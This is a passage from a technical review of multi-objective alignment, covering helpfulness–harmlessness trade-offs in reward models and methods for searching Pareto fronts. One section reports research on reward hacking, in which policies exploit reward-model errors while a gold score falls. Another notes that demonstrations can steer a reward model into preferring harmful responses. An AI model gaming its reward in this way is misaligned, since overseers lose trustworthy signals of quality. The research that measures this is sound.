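| Do Not Answer | 0.326 | 31.2% |

Retention was 0.62 and accuracy 61% across all the harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.57 and 50% across the helpfulness tasks. Retention therefore exceeded accuracy by about one point on harmlessness and six on helpfulness. Here it mostly measures how often the combined model is right, though it has some meaning beyond that.

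Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the combined model's scores were closer to zero than the specialists', even on pairs it ranked correctly. They describe this as weaker calibration. However, score gaps in a Bradley–Terry model represent predicted win rates, so a model that is wrong more often ought to have smaller gaps. Testing whether calibration had suffered would require comparing the predicted probabilities with actual error rates.

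### Do the objectives compete for the same neurons?

The behavioural tests don't show what happens inside the combined model. Tanwar and Atanasova looked at the neurons in each network's feed-forward layers, which transform the representation of each token separately. They ranked neurons by their average activation on text from the relevant part of the data and treated the top 10% as specific to that objective. Then they set those neurons to zero, a procedure called ablation, and ran the tests again.

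Removing the helpfulness model's top-ranked neurons lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points on average. The same test lowered the harmlessness model's accuracy on harmlessness tasks by almost 13 points (the paper's text gives 12). Removing randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy less, so the ranking finds neurons that matter. The drop ranged from zero in GPT-2 large's harmlessness model to 24 points in the largest SmolLM2 one.

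The ablated models also tended to improve at the opposite objective. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that these neurons promote their own objective and suppress the other, but much of the improvement could have come from the ablation making the reward scores noisier, which would push accuracy towards 50%. Removing the harmlessness model's neurons lowered its accuracy on XSTest refusals from 99% to 71% and raised its accuracy on requests that deserve an answer from 6% to 33%. The second figure also had little room to fall. GPT-2 medium is an exception, because its harmlessness model went past 50% in both directions after ablation, to 39% on refusals and 71% on answers, and noise alone would not reverse a preference.

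The sets of neurons specific to helpfulness and to harmlessness overlapped by about half, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the total number of distinct neurons in the two sets. Randomly selected neurons from the same layers overlapped by 30%. In the combined model, ablating the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons found in only one set lowered them by at most 1.2 points. With an overlap of about half, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but this difference in size does not explain so wide a gap.

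The shared neurons might hold something useful to both objectives, or training for each objective might push them in different directions. To find out which, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, running the combined model but replacing the activations of chosen neurons with those from either the specialist helpfulness model or the specialist harmlessness model. They scored each test +1 if the two patches shifted accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they shifted it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had any effect.

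| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| In one set only | 0.375 | 0.029 |

On the harmlessness tasks, the two specialists usually pushed the combined model in opposite directions through the shared neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives compete for these neurons and that this competition is a main cause of the combined model's losses.

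The patching shows that the shared neurons carry information about which response to prefer, but it is weaker evidence that the objectives compete. The specialists favour opposite responses on nearly every safety item, so patching any neurons that carry this preference would push the combined model in opposite directions, whether or not joint training had caused any harm. On the helpfulness tasks, the score is close to zero and hardly differs from the random comparison. A stronger test would intervene during training, such as by giving each objective its own neurons and checking whether the combined model's losses disappear. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest disentangling the shared neurons as future work.

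### Changing the balance with examples

Three separately trained models give three points on the trade-off between answering and refusing. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a single reward model that can produce many such points. Its input includes a few demonstrations, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If the demonstrations favour refusals, the model should score refusals higher, so the user can change the balance by changing the demonstrations, without retraining the model.

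The model gives each response two numbers, a utility $u$ and an evidence score $s$. For responses $a$ and $b$, these define

$$\mu=\sigma(u_a-u_b),\qquad \tau=\log(1+e^{s_a})+\log(1+e^{s_b})+1,$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted probability that $a$ wins, as in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and $\tau$ expresses how sure the model is of that probability. Together they describe a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The training loss rewards the model for favouring the response that people chose. It also penalises the Beta distribution for departing from a uniform one, and the weight of this penalty is $\lambda/N$ for $N$ demonstrations.

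Hong and colleagues prove that for any single comparison the loss has a unique minimum at

$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda},\qquad \tau^*=2+\frac{N}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in most of the experiments, the best predicted probability for the chosen response is 0.917 after one demonstration and 0.994 after sixteen. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing this probability towards 1. The formula depends on the number of demonstrations and not on whether they agree, so a rise in $\tau$ as a user adds examples is partly built into the training and does not show that the examples are consistent.

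Hong and colleagues trained versions of their steerable reward model on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which are also small but newer and larger than Tanwar and Atanasova's backbones. Accuracy on RM-Bench was 60.5% with one demonstration and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% without demonstrations and 67.8% with 64. The steerable model therefore needs many demonstrations to match a fixed one, and its main advantage is considerable control over which responses it prefers. On a safety dataset with reversed labels, 32 demonstrations were enough to make it prefer the harmful response 88% of the time.

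To measure the trade-off, they used RM-Bench's safety prompts, some of which call for an answer and others for a refusal. They varied the share of demonstrations that favoured answering from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. As the share rose, accuracy increased on prompts that call for an answer and decreased on prompts that call for a refusal. On Llama, accuracy ranged from about 20% to 100% for answering and from 75% to 100% for refusing. Ordinary reward models appear on the same plot as isolated points.

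The shape of the curve depends on the backbone. On Llama, some fixed reward models did slightly better than the steerable one in the middle of the range. On Qwen, the steerable model matched or dominated two of the three fixed models over most of the range. A team that had tried only Llama would have found a worse front and might have attributed it to the objectives rather than the backbone.

The hypervolume results are consistent with this. Measured from (0, 0), hypervolume rose by about 4% with more demonstrations, from under 0.95 to over 0.98. A scorer could reach 1 by making no mistakes on either kind of prompt, because the prompts that call for an answer are different from the ones that call for a refusal. The same is true of XSTest. Most of the trade-off on these tests therefore measures how well a reward model recognises the kind of request, and a better model can shrink it. Better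 recognition would not shrink the trade-off between two people who want different answers to the same request.

Hong and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics, where correctness was the only objective. They did not train a policy at different points on the curve.

### Attribute scores beside the single score

Tanwar and Atanasova's account of interference suggests that objectives should share as little of the network as possible, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that sharing helps. (This is a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*.) Their reward model has one backbone with two small output layers. One layer gives an overall score and is trained on chosen and rejected responses with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other scores each of several attributes, such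 as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and is trained to match ratings by minimising the squared error. Training adds the two losses, so both kinds of label shape the backbone.

They were mainly interested in reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors. To measure it, they used a larger reward model, trained on more human preference data, to provide a "gold" score. If the score used in training keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is reward hacking. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the highest-scoring one is kept. In the harder version of the test, the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data.

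With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, the gold score rose steadily under the joint model in both procedures. It held up even when Zhang and colleagues discarded the attribute scores after training and used only the overall score. Two competing methods each failed in one of the procedures. Training the two scorers separately and averaging their outputs worked in reinforcement learning but did worse in best-of-$n$ than the ordinary single-score model, apparently because the attribute scorer was weak. Reward hacking was less of a danger with the stronger 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, where even the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts.

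The joint model also ranked responses better. These are accuracies on RewardBench, with 40,000 preference comparisons and 20,000 responses that people had rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset:

| Scorer | Backbone | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Average of attribute scores | Gemma 2B | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Average of attribute scores | Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 79.9 |

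The overall score improved most in safety, from 66.2% to 81.1%, although HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings. This looks more like the benefit of extra supervision than the model learning to balance safety against something else, since the joint model was trained on 20,000 rated responses that the single-score model was not. In the reward hacking test on unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues kept only rated responses that also appeared in the preference data, so the joint model's advantage there must come from the ratings and not from new text.

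They offer a theorem to explain why the overall score works on its own. Under certain conditions, a response with overall score $r_s$ and attribute scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \;\ge\; c\,r_s-\varepsilon,$$

with constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. A high overall score then guarantees a certain average over the attributes. But one of the conditions is that the preference labels and the summed attribute ratings are positively correlated, so the theorem assumes that the objectives mostly agree. It also bounds only the average, which can hide one very low attribute score.

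This may be why the two studies reach such different conclusions. Learning to judge helpfulness helps a backbone judge correctness, and vice versa, because the two usually go together, whereas refusing and answering do not, at least for a small model that struggles to tell which requests are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also used separate output layers for the overall score and the attributes, while Tanwar and Atanasova's combined model used a single number for both objectives. Neither study varied these features separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

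The evidence on reward hacking is also incomplete, because the gold judge returns a single score, which a policy could raise while one attribute got steadily worse. To rule that out, someone would have to rate the policy's responses on each attribute separately as training went on.

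## Which trade-offs can each kind of search find?

A team that scores each objective separately still has to choose which policies to train and compare. It will notice a trade-off only if its search produces policies on both sides of that trade-off. Every search method covers some parts of the Pareto front better than others, and the most common one, training on weighted sums, can miss a balanced policy.

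### An option that no weighted sum selects

Suppose a policy can respond to a risky request with a full answer (A), a cautious partial answer (B) or a flat refusal (C). The scores are invented, and the last column is explained below.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights | Largest weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
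| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the three dominates another, so all of them are on the front. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, A scores $w$, C scores $1-w$ and B always scores 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so B never has the highest score. On a plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which makes the front non-convex.

Chebyshev scalarisation can select B. It starts from the ideal point, which combines the best achievable score on each objective, here (1, 1). It then picks the policy that solves

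$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\lambda_i\big(r_i^*-r_i(\pi)\big),$$

where $r_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average score on objective $i$, $r_i^*$ is the best average that any policy achieves on it, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, A falls 1 short of the ideal on harmlessness, a weighted gap of 0.5. B falls 0.6 short on both objectives, a weighted gap of 0.3, so B wins. It goes on winning for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

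Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that every policy on the front minimises this largest gap for some choice of positive weights. (Their formula also adds a small constant to each gap.) But a policy that minimises the largest gap may not be on the front, because the rule ignores every other gap. For example, a fourth response scoring 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness would dominate B, but with equal weights both would have a largest gap of 0.3. If only one policy minimises the largest gap, it is on the front. The rule also needs the ideal point, which a team can estimate only by first training a policy to maximise each objective.

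### Random policies can fill the dent

B is on the front only because each option is a single fixed response. A policy that chooses A or C with equal probability averages 0.5 on each objective, which is higher than B's 0.4 on both. If random policies are allowed, B is no longer on the front, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

Whenever two policies are available, so is a policy that picks one of them at random, and its average scores lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, so its boundary has no dents. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in that case, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the scores with strictly positive weights.

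Their proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every episode has the same length and starts from the same state. It also assumes that each objective is an expected total reward, and that the search covers all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) and finds every exact maximiser of each weighted sum. If only deterministic policies are allowed, weighted sums may miss part of the front, as they miss B.

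Finding every maximiser is difficult when policies tie. If policies can choose responses at random, the front in the example is the straight line from A to C. Any weight on helpfulness above 0.5 selects A, and any weight below it selects C. At 0.5 all the mixtures tie, so a training run could return any of them. Chebyshev scalarisation separates them, because a weight of $\lambda$ on helpfulness selects the policy that gives response A with probability $\lambda$. Qiu and colleagues recommend it partly for this control.

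The convexity argument is correct, but it applies only to averages, not to individual responses. The coin-tossing policy gives a dangerous answer half the time and a useless refusal the other half, so its average looks balanced although every response is one-sided. Chebyshev scalarisation of the averages still ranks the coin toss above B, because its largest weighted gap is 0.25 and B's is 0.3. To favour B, a team would have to apply Chebyshev scalarisation to each response before averaging, which would give the coin toss a gap of 0.5 every time. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages.

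Most developers want a policy that answers innocent requests and refuses dangerous ones, but its average score can be middling, like that of a policy that answers or refuses at random. To tell the two apart, developers need the scores of individual responses, grouped by the kind of request.

Real training can also bring back the dents in the Pareto front. Fine-tuning reaches only some stochastic policies, depending on the architecture, the starting point and the strength of the KL penalty. A single network may be unable to reproduce a random choice between two other networks, and averaging their parameters is not the same as choosing at random between their outputs. Many systems also generate text by greedy decoding, which makes the policy deterministic by always taking the most probable token. A developer could restore the mixtures by keeping both models and picking one at random for each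 request, but would then also get the models' one-sided responses.

Even where the front has no dents, a training run can stop at a poor solution and leave a gap in the measured front. The true front is unknown in real applications, so *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) compares search methods by the fronts they produce under the same training procedure.

### One training run for each set of weights

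In the most direct search, which Rame and colleagues describe, the team chooses a grid of weights, uses each set of weights to combine the objectives into a weighted sum, and trains a separate policy with each sum as its reward. Once the team learns what a user wants, it picks the policy that best meets that preference on validation data. With two objectives and steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 sets of weights. With steps of 0.2, it has 21 sets for three objectives and 56 for four.

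An even grid of weights does not give an even spread of policies. Take responses A and C alone, with a reference policy that gives each half the time and a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1. The optimal policy then gives response A with probability $\sigma\big((2w-1)/\beta\big)$:

| Weight on helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

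Of the 11 policies with weights spaced evenly from 0 to 1, eight each give a single response at least 98% of the time. A team that plotted all 11 would see two clusters with three points between them, and might conclude that the objectives allow hardly any compromise. The team would have to choose weights between 0.39 and 0.61 to get policies that give response A 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the time.

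Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, propose a correction. As the weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1, the solution moves along the front at a speed $v(w)$, the rate at which its scores change. The fraction of the front's length that it has covered by weight $w$ is

$$\Phi(w)=\frac{\int_0^w v(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 v(p)\,dp}.$$

Choosing $w_n=\Phi^{-1}(n/N)$ for $n=0,\dots,N$ therefore spaces $N+1$ solutions evenly. Nobody knows $\Phi$ beforehand, so SURF estimates it during training. It begins with evenly spaced weights, trains each policy for a limited number of steps and measures the distances between neighbouring policies' scores. It uses these distances to update its estimate of $\Phi$ and moves the weights towards the long gaps. It then resumes training from the current policies and repeats the cycle.

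The theory behind SURF covers two objectives. It relies on the KL penalty, which gives every weight a single best policy and so removes the ties described above. Like Qiu and colleagues' result, it also assumes that the search can reach the policies it needs.

One test was Deep Sea Treasure, a standard simulated task in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. With even weights, the longest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17 times the shortest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45 and doubled the hypervolume. The language-model test used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward model for quality and another for factual faithfulness. There, SURF reduced the ratio from 5.9 to 2.9 and raised the hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03.

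The language-model evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Jiang and colleagues evaluated the policies on ten batches of 64 prompts. The standard deviation across batches was about 0.3 for each hypervolume and 5.35 for SURF's gap ratio, and these figures do not include variation between training runs. SURF also can only space out solutions that the underlying scalarisation can reach. With a weighted sum, it will miss solutions in non-convex parts of the front, although Jiang and colleagues also improved the spacing on two artificial non-convex fronts by using Chebyshev scalarisation.

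### Interpolating specialised models

Rame and colleagues wanted to avoid training a new policy for every set of weights. Their method, rewarded soups, starts from one pretrained model and trains a separate specialist on each objective. It then averages the specialists' parameters:

$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

Changing the coefficients $\lambda_i$ gives a new policy without further training, so two specialists define a continuous range of policies between them. The team evaluates some of these on validation data and keeps the one that suits the user.

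Parameter averaging relies on the hypothesis that, on every objective, the averaged network scores at least as well as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores. Rame and colleagues tested this hypothesis across several tasks. A policy that picked specialist $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ would score that weighted average, so the hypothesis means that the averaged network is at least as good as a random choice between specialists. It is more plausible when the specialists stay close to their shared starting point, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

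The three-option example suggests why soups can resemble policies trained on weighted sums. Suppose a policy stores one number for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, training on helpfulness gives the numbers (10, 4, 0) and training on harmlessness gives (0, 4, 10). Their average is (5, 4, 5), exactly the result of training on the equally weighted sum. Both the soup and the weighted-sum policy therefore choose A and C 42% of the time each, and B only 16%. A real network's parameters affect its outputs through many non-linear layers, so the match is approximate at best.

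Rame and colleagues found that soups closely matched per-weight training when the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model summarised text, with one reward model judging completeness and the other factuality. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower was better. The soups scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for per-weight training, and did slightly better on Reddit posts, with 1.176 against 1.186. For the other language tasks, they compared the soups with a single policy trained on the average reward. The reward models in those tasks all judged whether an answer was adequate, so the objectives may not have conflicted much.

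Later results were less favourable. In Jiang and colleagues' Deep Sea Treasure test, the soups were almost perfectly spaced but lay below the front, so regular spacing alone is not evidence of a good search. On the Reddit task, their soups did much worse than ordinary per-weight training, with a hypervolume of 0.75 against 3.76. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model and limited training budget may be the cause.

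### Maximising hypervolume

If a team trains its policies separately, several of them may turn out alike. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, give two reasons: randomly drawn weights may be similar, and even with different weights, separate runs may settle on similar solutions. Their method, HaM, trains the policies together and rewards them for the hypervolume of the whole set. For two policies with scores $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, this is the combined area of two rectangles:

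$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2-\min(a_1,a_2)\,\min(b_1,b_2).$$

Policies at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) together cover 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.39, where the last term subtracts their overlap. Two copies of the first policy would cover only 0.24. This encourages the policies to spread out without anyone having to choose weights in advance.

Hypervolume can favour an option inside a dent, but the result depends on the reference point. Measured from (0, 0), response B covers 0.16, while A and C cover nothing because each scores zero on one objective. A search would then keep B and gain no hypervolume by adding the extremes, whereas a weighted sum would keep the extremes and miss B. Measured from (−0.1, −0.1), B covers 0.25, A and C cover 0.11 each, and all three cover 0.37 together. The search would choose B first and then gain hypervolume by adding A and C.

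Mukherjee and colleagues argue that gradient-based training should work well because hypervolume has diminishing returns, meaning a policy never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. That property provides a guarantee when policies are chosen one at a time from a fixed list, but it doesn't stop gradient training from getting stuck. A policy dominated by another adds no hypervolume, and a small improvement to it still adds none, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move it.

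HaM's scores also differ from the average rewards in the other methods. HaM learns from a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, and a policy scores higher on an objective when it assigns higher probability to responses that a reward model rates highly. During training, HaM therefore does not score the policy's own responses.

By default there are five policies, which share most of one network to save memory but have separate output layers. Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM on OPT language models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They report better fronts than two baselines, one trained on weighted sums and the other on text labelled with its reward scores. Five policies can still leave large parts of the front uncovered, particularly with more than two objectives.

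### Evolving combinations of frozen experts

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) combine specialists with hypervolume. They train one specialist for each objective, as in rewarded soups, then freeze the specialists. A small gating network uses the model's internal state at each layer to set how much each specialist contributes there. The mixture can therefore vary by prompt and layer, whereas an ordinary soup uses the same coefficients throughout.

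The search uses a population of 20 gating networks for two objectives, or 40 for three. In each generation, it creates new networks by combining the parameters of existing ones and adding random changes. It scores old and new networks on a fresh sample of prompts and discards any network that another dominates. It then refills the population by repeatedly choosing the remaining network that adds the most hypervolume. When a user supplies weights, the system selects the network in the final population that best fits those weights.

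Kong and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on three tasks. "Safety questions" covers helpfulness and safety, "Assistant" covers harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and "Summaries" covers quality, faithfulness and a further reward-model score. They compared it with training a separate model for each set of weights and with several methods that don't need retraining when the weights change, including rewarded soups. The scores below are averages over 11 sets of weights for the first task and 21 for each of the others, with every objective rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

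| Task | Measure | Rewarded soups | Per-weight training | Evolutionary Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | Weighted sum (higher is better) | 0.750 | 0.709 | 0.776 |
| Safety questions | Largest weighted gap (lower is better) | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.135 |
| Summaries | Weighted sum | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Summaries | Largest weighted gap | 0.200 | 0.268 | 0.159 |
| Assistant | Weighted sum | 0.701 | 0.746 | 0.732 |
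| Assistant | Largest weighted gap | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.149 |

Evolutionary Soups has the best average in every row except the weighted sum for the assistant, where per-weight training does better. But by weighted sum, per-weight training beats Evolutionary Soups on 4 of the 11 sets of weights for safety questions, 9 of 21 for summaries and 11 of 21 for the assistant. Some of these leads are large. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on humour, the assistant trained for those weights scored 0.830, compared with 0.714 for Evolutionary Soups.

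The fronts show a similar pattern. On safety questions, Evolutionary Soups roughly matched per-weight training and reached well beyond the ordinary soups. On summaries, most methods' fronts lay close together. On the assistant task, per-weight training covered the widest area but did badly at the high-harmlessness end.

Kong and colleagues treat per-weight training as an upper bound on what the other methods could achieve, but their own scores suggest that many of those runs went badly. On safety questions, the policy trained with all the weight on safety scored 0.651, whereas the safety specialist used in the soups scored 0.960 on the same objective. Another policy, trained with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety, scored 0.737. If that same policy were rescored with the weights shifted by 0.1, it would score at least 0.737 in one direction or the other. Yet the policies trained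 for the two neighbouring weightings scored only 0.680 and 0.592, so at least one of them did worse on its own weighting than the 0.4/0.6 policy would have. The low averages for per-weight training therefore reflect imperfect optimisation as well as any limit of weighted sums.

The selection step also gives Evolutionary Soups an advantage. Kong and colleagues picked the Evolutionary Soups candidate that best matched each set of weights, but they used each per-weight policy only for its own weights, even when a policy for nearby weights would have done better. They did not give rewarded soups a selection step either, although Rame and colleagues' original recipe includes one. Kong and colleagues ran Evolutionary Soups and rewarded soups with three random seeds and the other methods only once.

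Kong and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to non-convex regions that weighted sums cannot reach. This is possible because they used greedy decoding, which makes the policies deterministic. But a higher weighted sum doesn't support this explanation, because a policy in such a region never has the highest weighted sum. Those gains must come from something else, such as more flexible mixing, better optimisation or the selection step. The smaller Chebyshev gaps are more relevant evidence, though better optimisation would shrink them too.

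Another experiment, on safety questions, compared the full method with a version that used the same mixing coefficients at every layer. The full method raised hypervolume from 0.654 to 0.807 on Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.871 to 0.888 on Qwen2-7B. As with Hong and colleagues' steerable reward model, the measured front depends heavily on the backbone.

Kong and colleagues also give example responses to a prompt asking how to hack a computer network. The candidate with the highest safety score gives a bare refusal, scoring 0.30 on helpfulness and 0.79 on safety. A more balanced candidate also refuses but suggests legitimate ways to learn about network security, and scores 0.65 and 0.74. A search for safety alone would have returned only the bare refusal. However, Kong and colleagues chose the candidates separately for each prompt, so these examples do not come from a single policy that balances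 helpfulness and safety well on every prompt.

This search can combine the frozen experts' abilities in new ways but cannot teach them anything. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap between the search and full training on the assistant task. If no combination of the experts can produce a good reply to a dangerous request, the search will find a trade-off that further training might have removed.

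## What has a multi-objective search in reward model training found?

All of these searches produce policies. A search can also be run one step earlier, over the data that trains the reward model. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this with five objectives. (This team is different from both teams cited earlier as Zhang and colleagues.) The paper mainly contributes an optimisation algorithm with a convergence proof, and the reward model is one of its test cases. The search finds trade-offs, but they probably arise mostly because a single score has to match five different labels.

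### Choosing the training data

The data comes from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a public set of 37,120 responses. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A higher rating is not always better. A 4 for verbosity means the answer is long and detailed, and a 4 for complexity means it uses an expert's vocabulary, which would not suit a beginner.

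The search has two levels. At the lower level, a reward model learns from several training sets, each with its own weight. At the upper level, the algorithm adjusts those weights to reduce the reward model's errors on five validation sets, one for each attribute:

$$\min_{x,y}\;\big(f_1(y),\dots,f_5(y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\in\arg\min_{y'}\sum_{n} w_n(x)\,g_n(y'),\qquad w_n(x)=\frac{e^{x_n}}{\sum_m e^{x_m}}.$$

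Here $y$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $f_s$ is the squared error on validation set $s$, and $g_n$ is the squared error on training set $n$. The weights $w_n$ are positive and sum to 1. If no reward model minimises all five errors at once, the solution is a Pareto front. The method could help a developer who has several datasets of unknown origin find out which qualities each one favours.

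### One formula for both levels

The obvious procedure is to fit a reward model for one set of weights, measure its errors, adjust the weights and fit it again. Zhang and colleagues avoid this nested loop by replacing the lower level with a condition. At the best fit, the slope of the weighted training loss $g$ is zero for every parameter. They combine the five validation errors by Chebyshev scalarisation, so the aim is to lower the largest weighted error. The algorithm then minimises

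$$P=\rho+\frac{u}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_i}\right)^{2}+\frac{v}{2}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(\lambda_s f_s+\delta_s-\rho\big)^{2},\qquad \delta_s\ge 0.$$

The variable $\rho$ acts as a ceiling on the weighted errors $\lambda_s f_s$, and the algorithm tries to lower it. The $u$ term penalises a reward model that departs from the best fit to its training data. The $v$ term penalises any weighted error above the ceiling. If an error is below the ceiling, the slack variable $\delta_s$ makes up the difference, so there is no penalty. Each step moves all the variables slightly downhill and resets any negative slack to zero. In the researchers' tests, this was much faster than running a nested loop.

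Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves every objective. Such a point need not be on the Pareto front. Replacing the lower level with a zero-slope condition also requires the training loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) in the reward model's parameters, because otherwise the slope can be zero where the fit is poor. Their experiment used a multi-layer network, whose loss is generally not convex, so the proof does not cover it.

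In this formula, the validation labels can also influence the reward model directly, because the errors $f_s$ depend on $y$. Each step moves the reward model towards those labels, within the limit set by the $u$ term. Zhang and colleagues report errors on the same validation sets, so some of the improvement may come from fitting those sets rather than from choosing better training data.

### Five runs, each favouring one attribute

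The three training sets contained the same prompts and responses with different scores: coherence ratings, verbosity ratings and random numbers. The reward model was a small network that received each text as a list of 500 numbers. The paper gives the network a depth of 500 and a width of 5, but may have swapped the two. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, for 3,000 steps.

The search explored the Pareto front with five preference vectors, each of which put a weight of 0.96 on one attribute and 0.01 on each of the others. Under Chebyshev scalarisation, another attribute affects the result only if its error is at least 96 times the preferred attribute's error. If predictions stay between 0 and 4, no squared error can exceed 16, so the preferred error would have to fall below 0.17 before any other attribute mattered. To reach that level, the reward model would need to explain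 more than 70% of the variation in the preferred ratings, so each run probably optimised only its preferred attribute.

Zhang and colleagues added five runs with weights of 0.84 and 0.04, still a ratio of 21 to 1. They did not try equal weights in this experiment, so the results cover the ends of the front and provide little information about compromises in the middle.

The paper compares methods by plotting the reciprocal of each error, so that larger is better, and measuring the area each method covers. Its method covered 1.67 times the area of MOML, 1.36 times that of FORUM and 1.56 times that of MoCo, three existing methods for two-level problems with several objectives. None of the three is designed to explore the front, so a set of specialists had a built-in advantage. The paper gives no formula for the area. If it is the area of a polygon with one corner on each of five axes, it grows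 with the square of the scores, and a ratio of 1.36 would mean reciprocal errors about 17% higher.

Complexity and verbosity behaved alike, and differently from helpfulness, correctness and coherence. This finding bears most directly on hidden trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues explain that complexity and verbosity concern redundancy and length, while the other three concern content. They say that their algorithm captures this distinction and that the competing methods miss it. However, HelpSteer's guidelines define complexity by vocabulary and expertise.

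### One score cannot match two labels

Suppose annotators give a response 4 for coherence and 2 for verbosity. A reward model that returns a single score $s$ has squared errors of $(s-4)^2$ and $(s-2)^2$:

| Score | Error on coherence | Error on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

Every score from 2 to 4 is Pareto-optimal, because moving closer to one label moves the score away from the other. Yet there is no conflict in the response itself, which is both perfectly coherent and moderately long. A reward model with two outputs could predict 4 for coherence and 2 for length, which would reduce both errors to zero and shrink the Pareto front to a single point.

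The paper does not specify how many outputs its reward model has, but the rest of the set-up suggests a single output. The formulas compare one predicted score with each label, and the input does not specify which attribute to predict. The training sets contain no ratings for helpfulness, correctness or complexity, so separate outputs for those attributes would have had no training labels.

If the reward model has a single output, and the coherence labels have weight $w$ and the verbosity labels have weight $1-w$, the best score for this response is $4w+2(1-w)=2+2w$. All the training sets contain the same responses, so a flexible enough model learns the weighted average of their labels. The random scores mostly add a constant, since the text doesn't predict them. Searching over the data mix is therefore much the same as searching over weighted sums of coherence and verbosity.

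Zhang and colleagues also ran two methods that combine the validation errors in a weighted sum, and found that favouring an attribute did not reliably improve it. They attribute this to the non-convexity of the problem. But in the two-label example, a weighted sum can select every point on the front by varying $w$. The irregular results may therefore come from poor optimisation or the limits of the network, rather than from a trade-off that weighted sums cannot reach.

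Even the grouping of attributes could arise without the reward model learning anything about the responses. Suppose it gives every response the same score $c$. Its average squared error on an attribute is then the variance of the ratings plus the squared distance between $c$ and their mean. With the means and standard deviations that Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer, this gives:

| Attribute | Mean rating | Error if every score is 3 | Error if every score is 1.5 |
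|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 1.01 | 2.77 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 0.68 | 3.83 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 3.10 | 0.68 |
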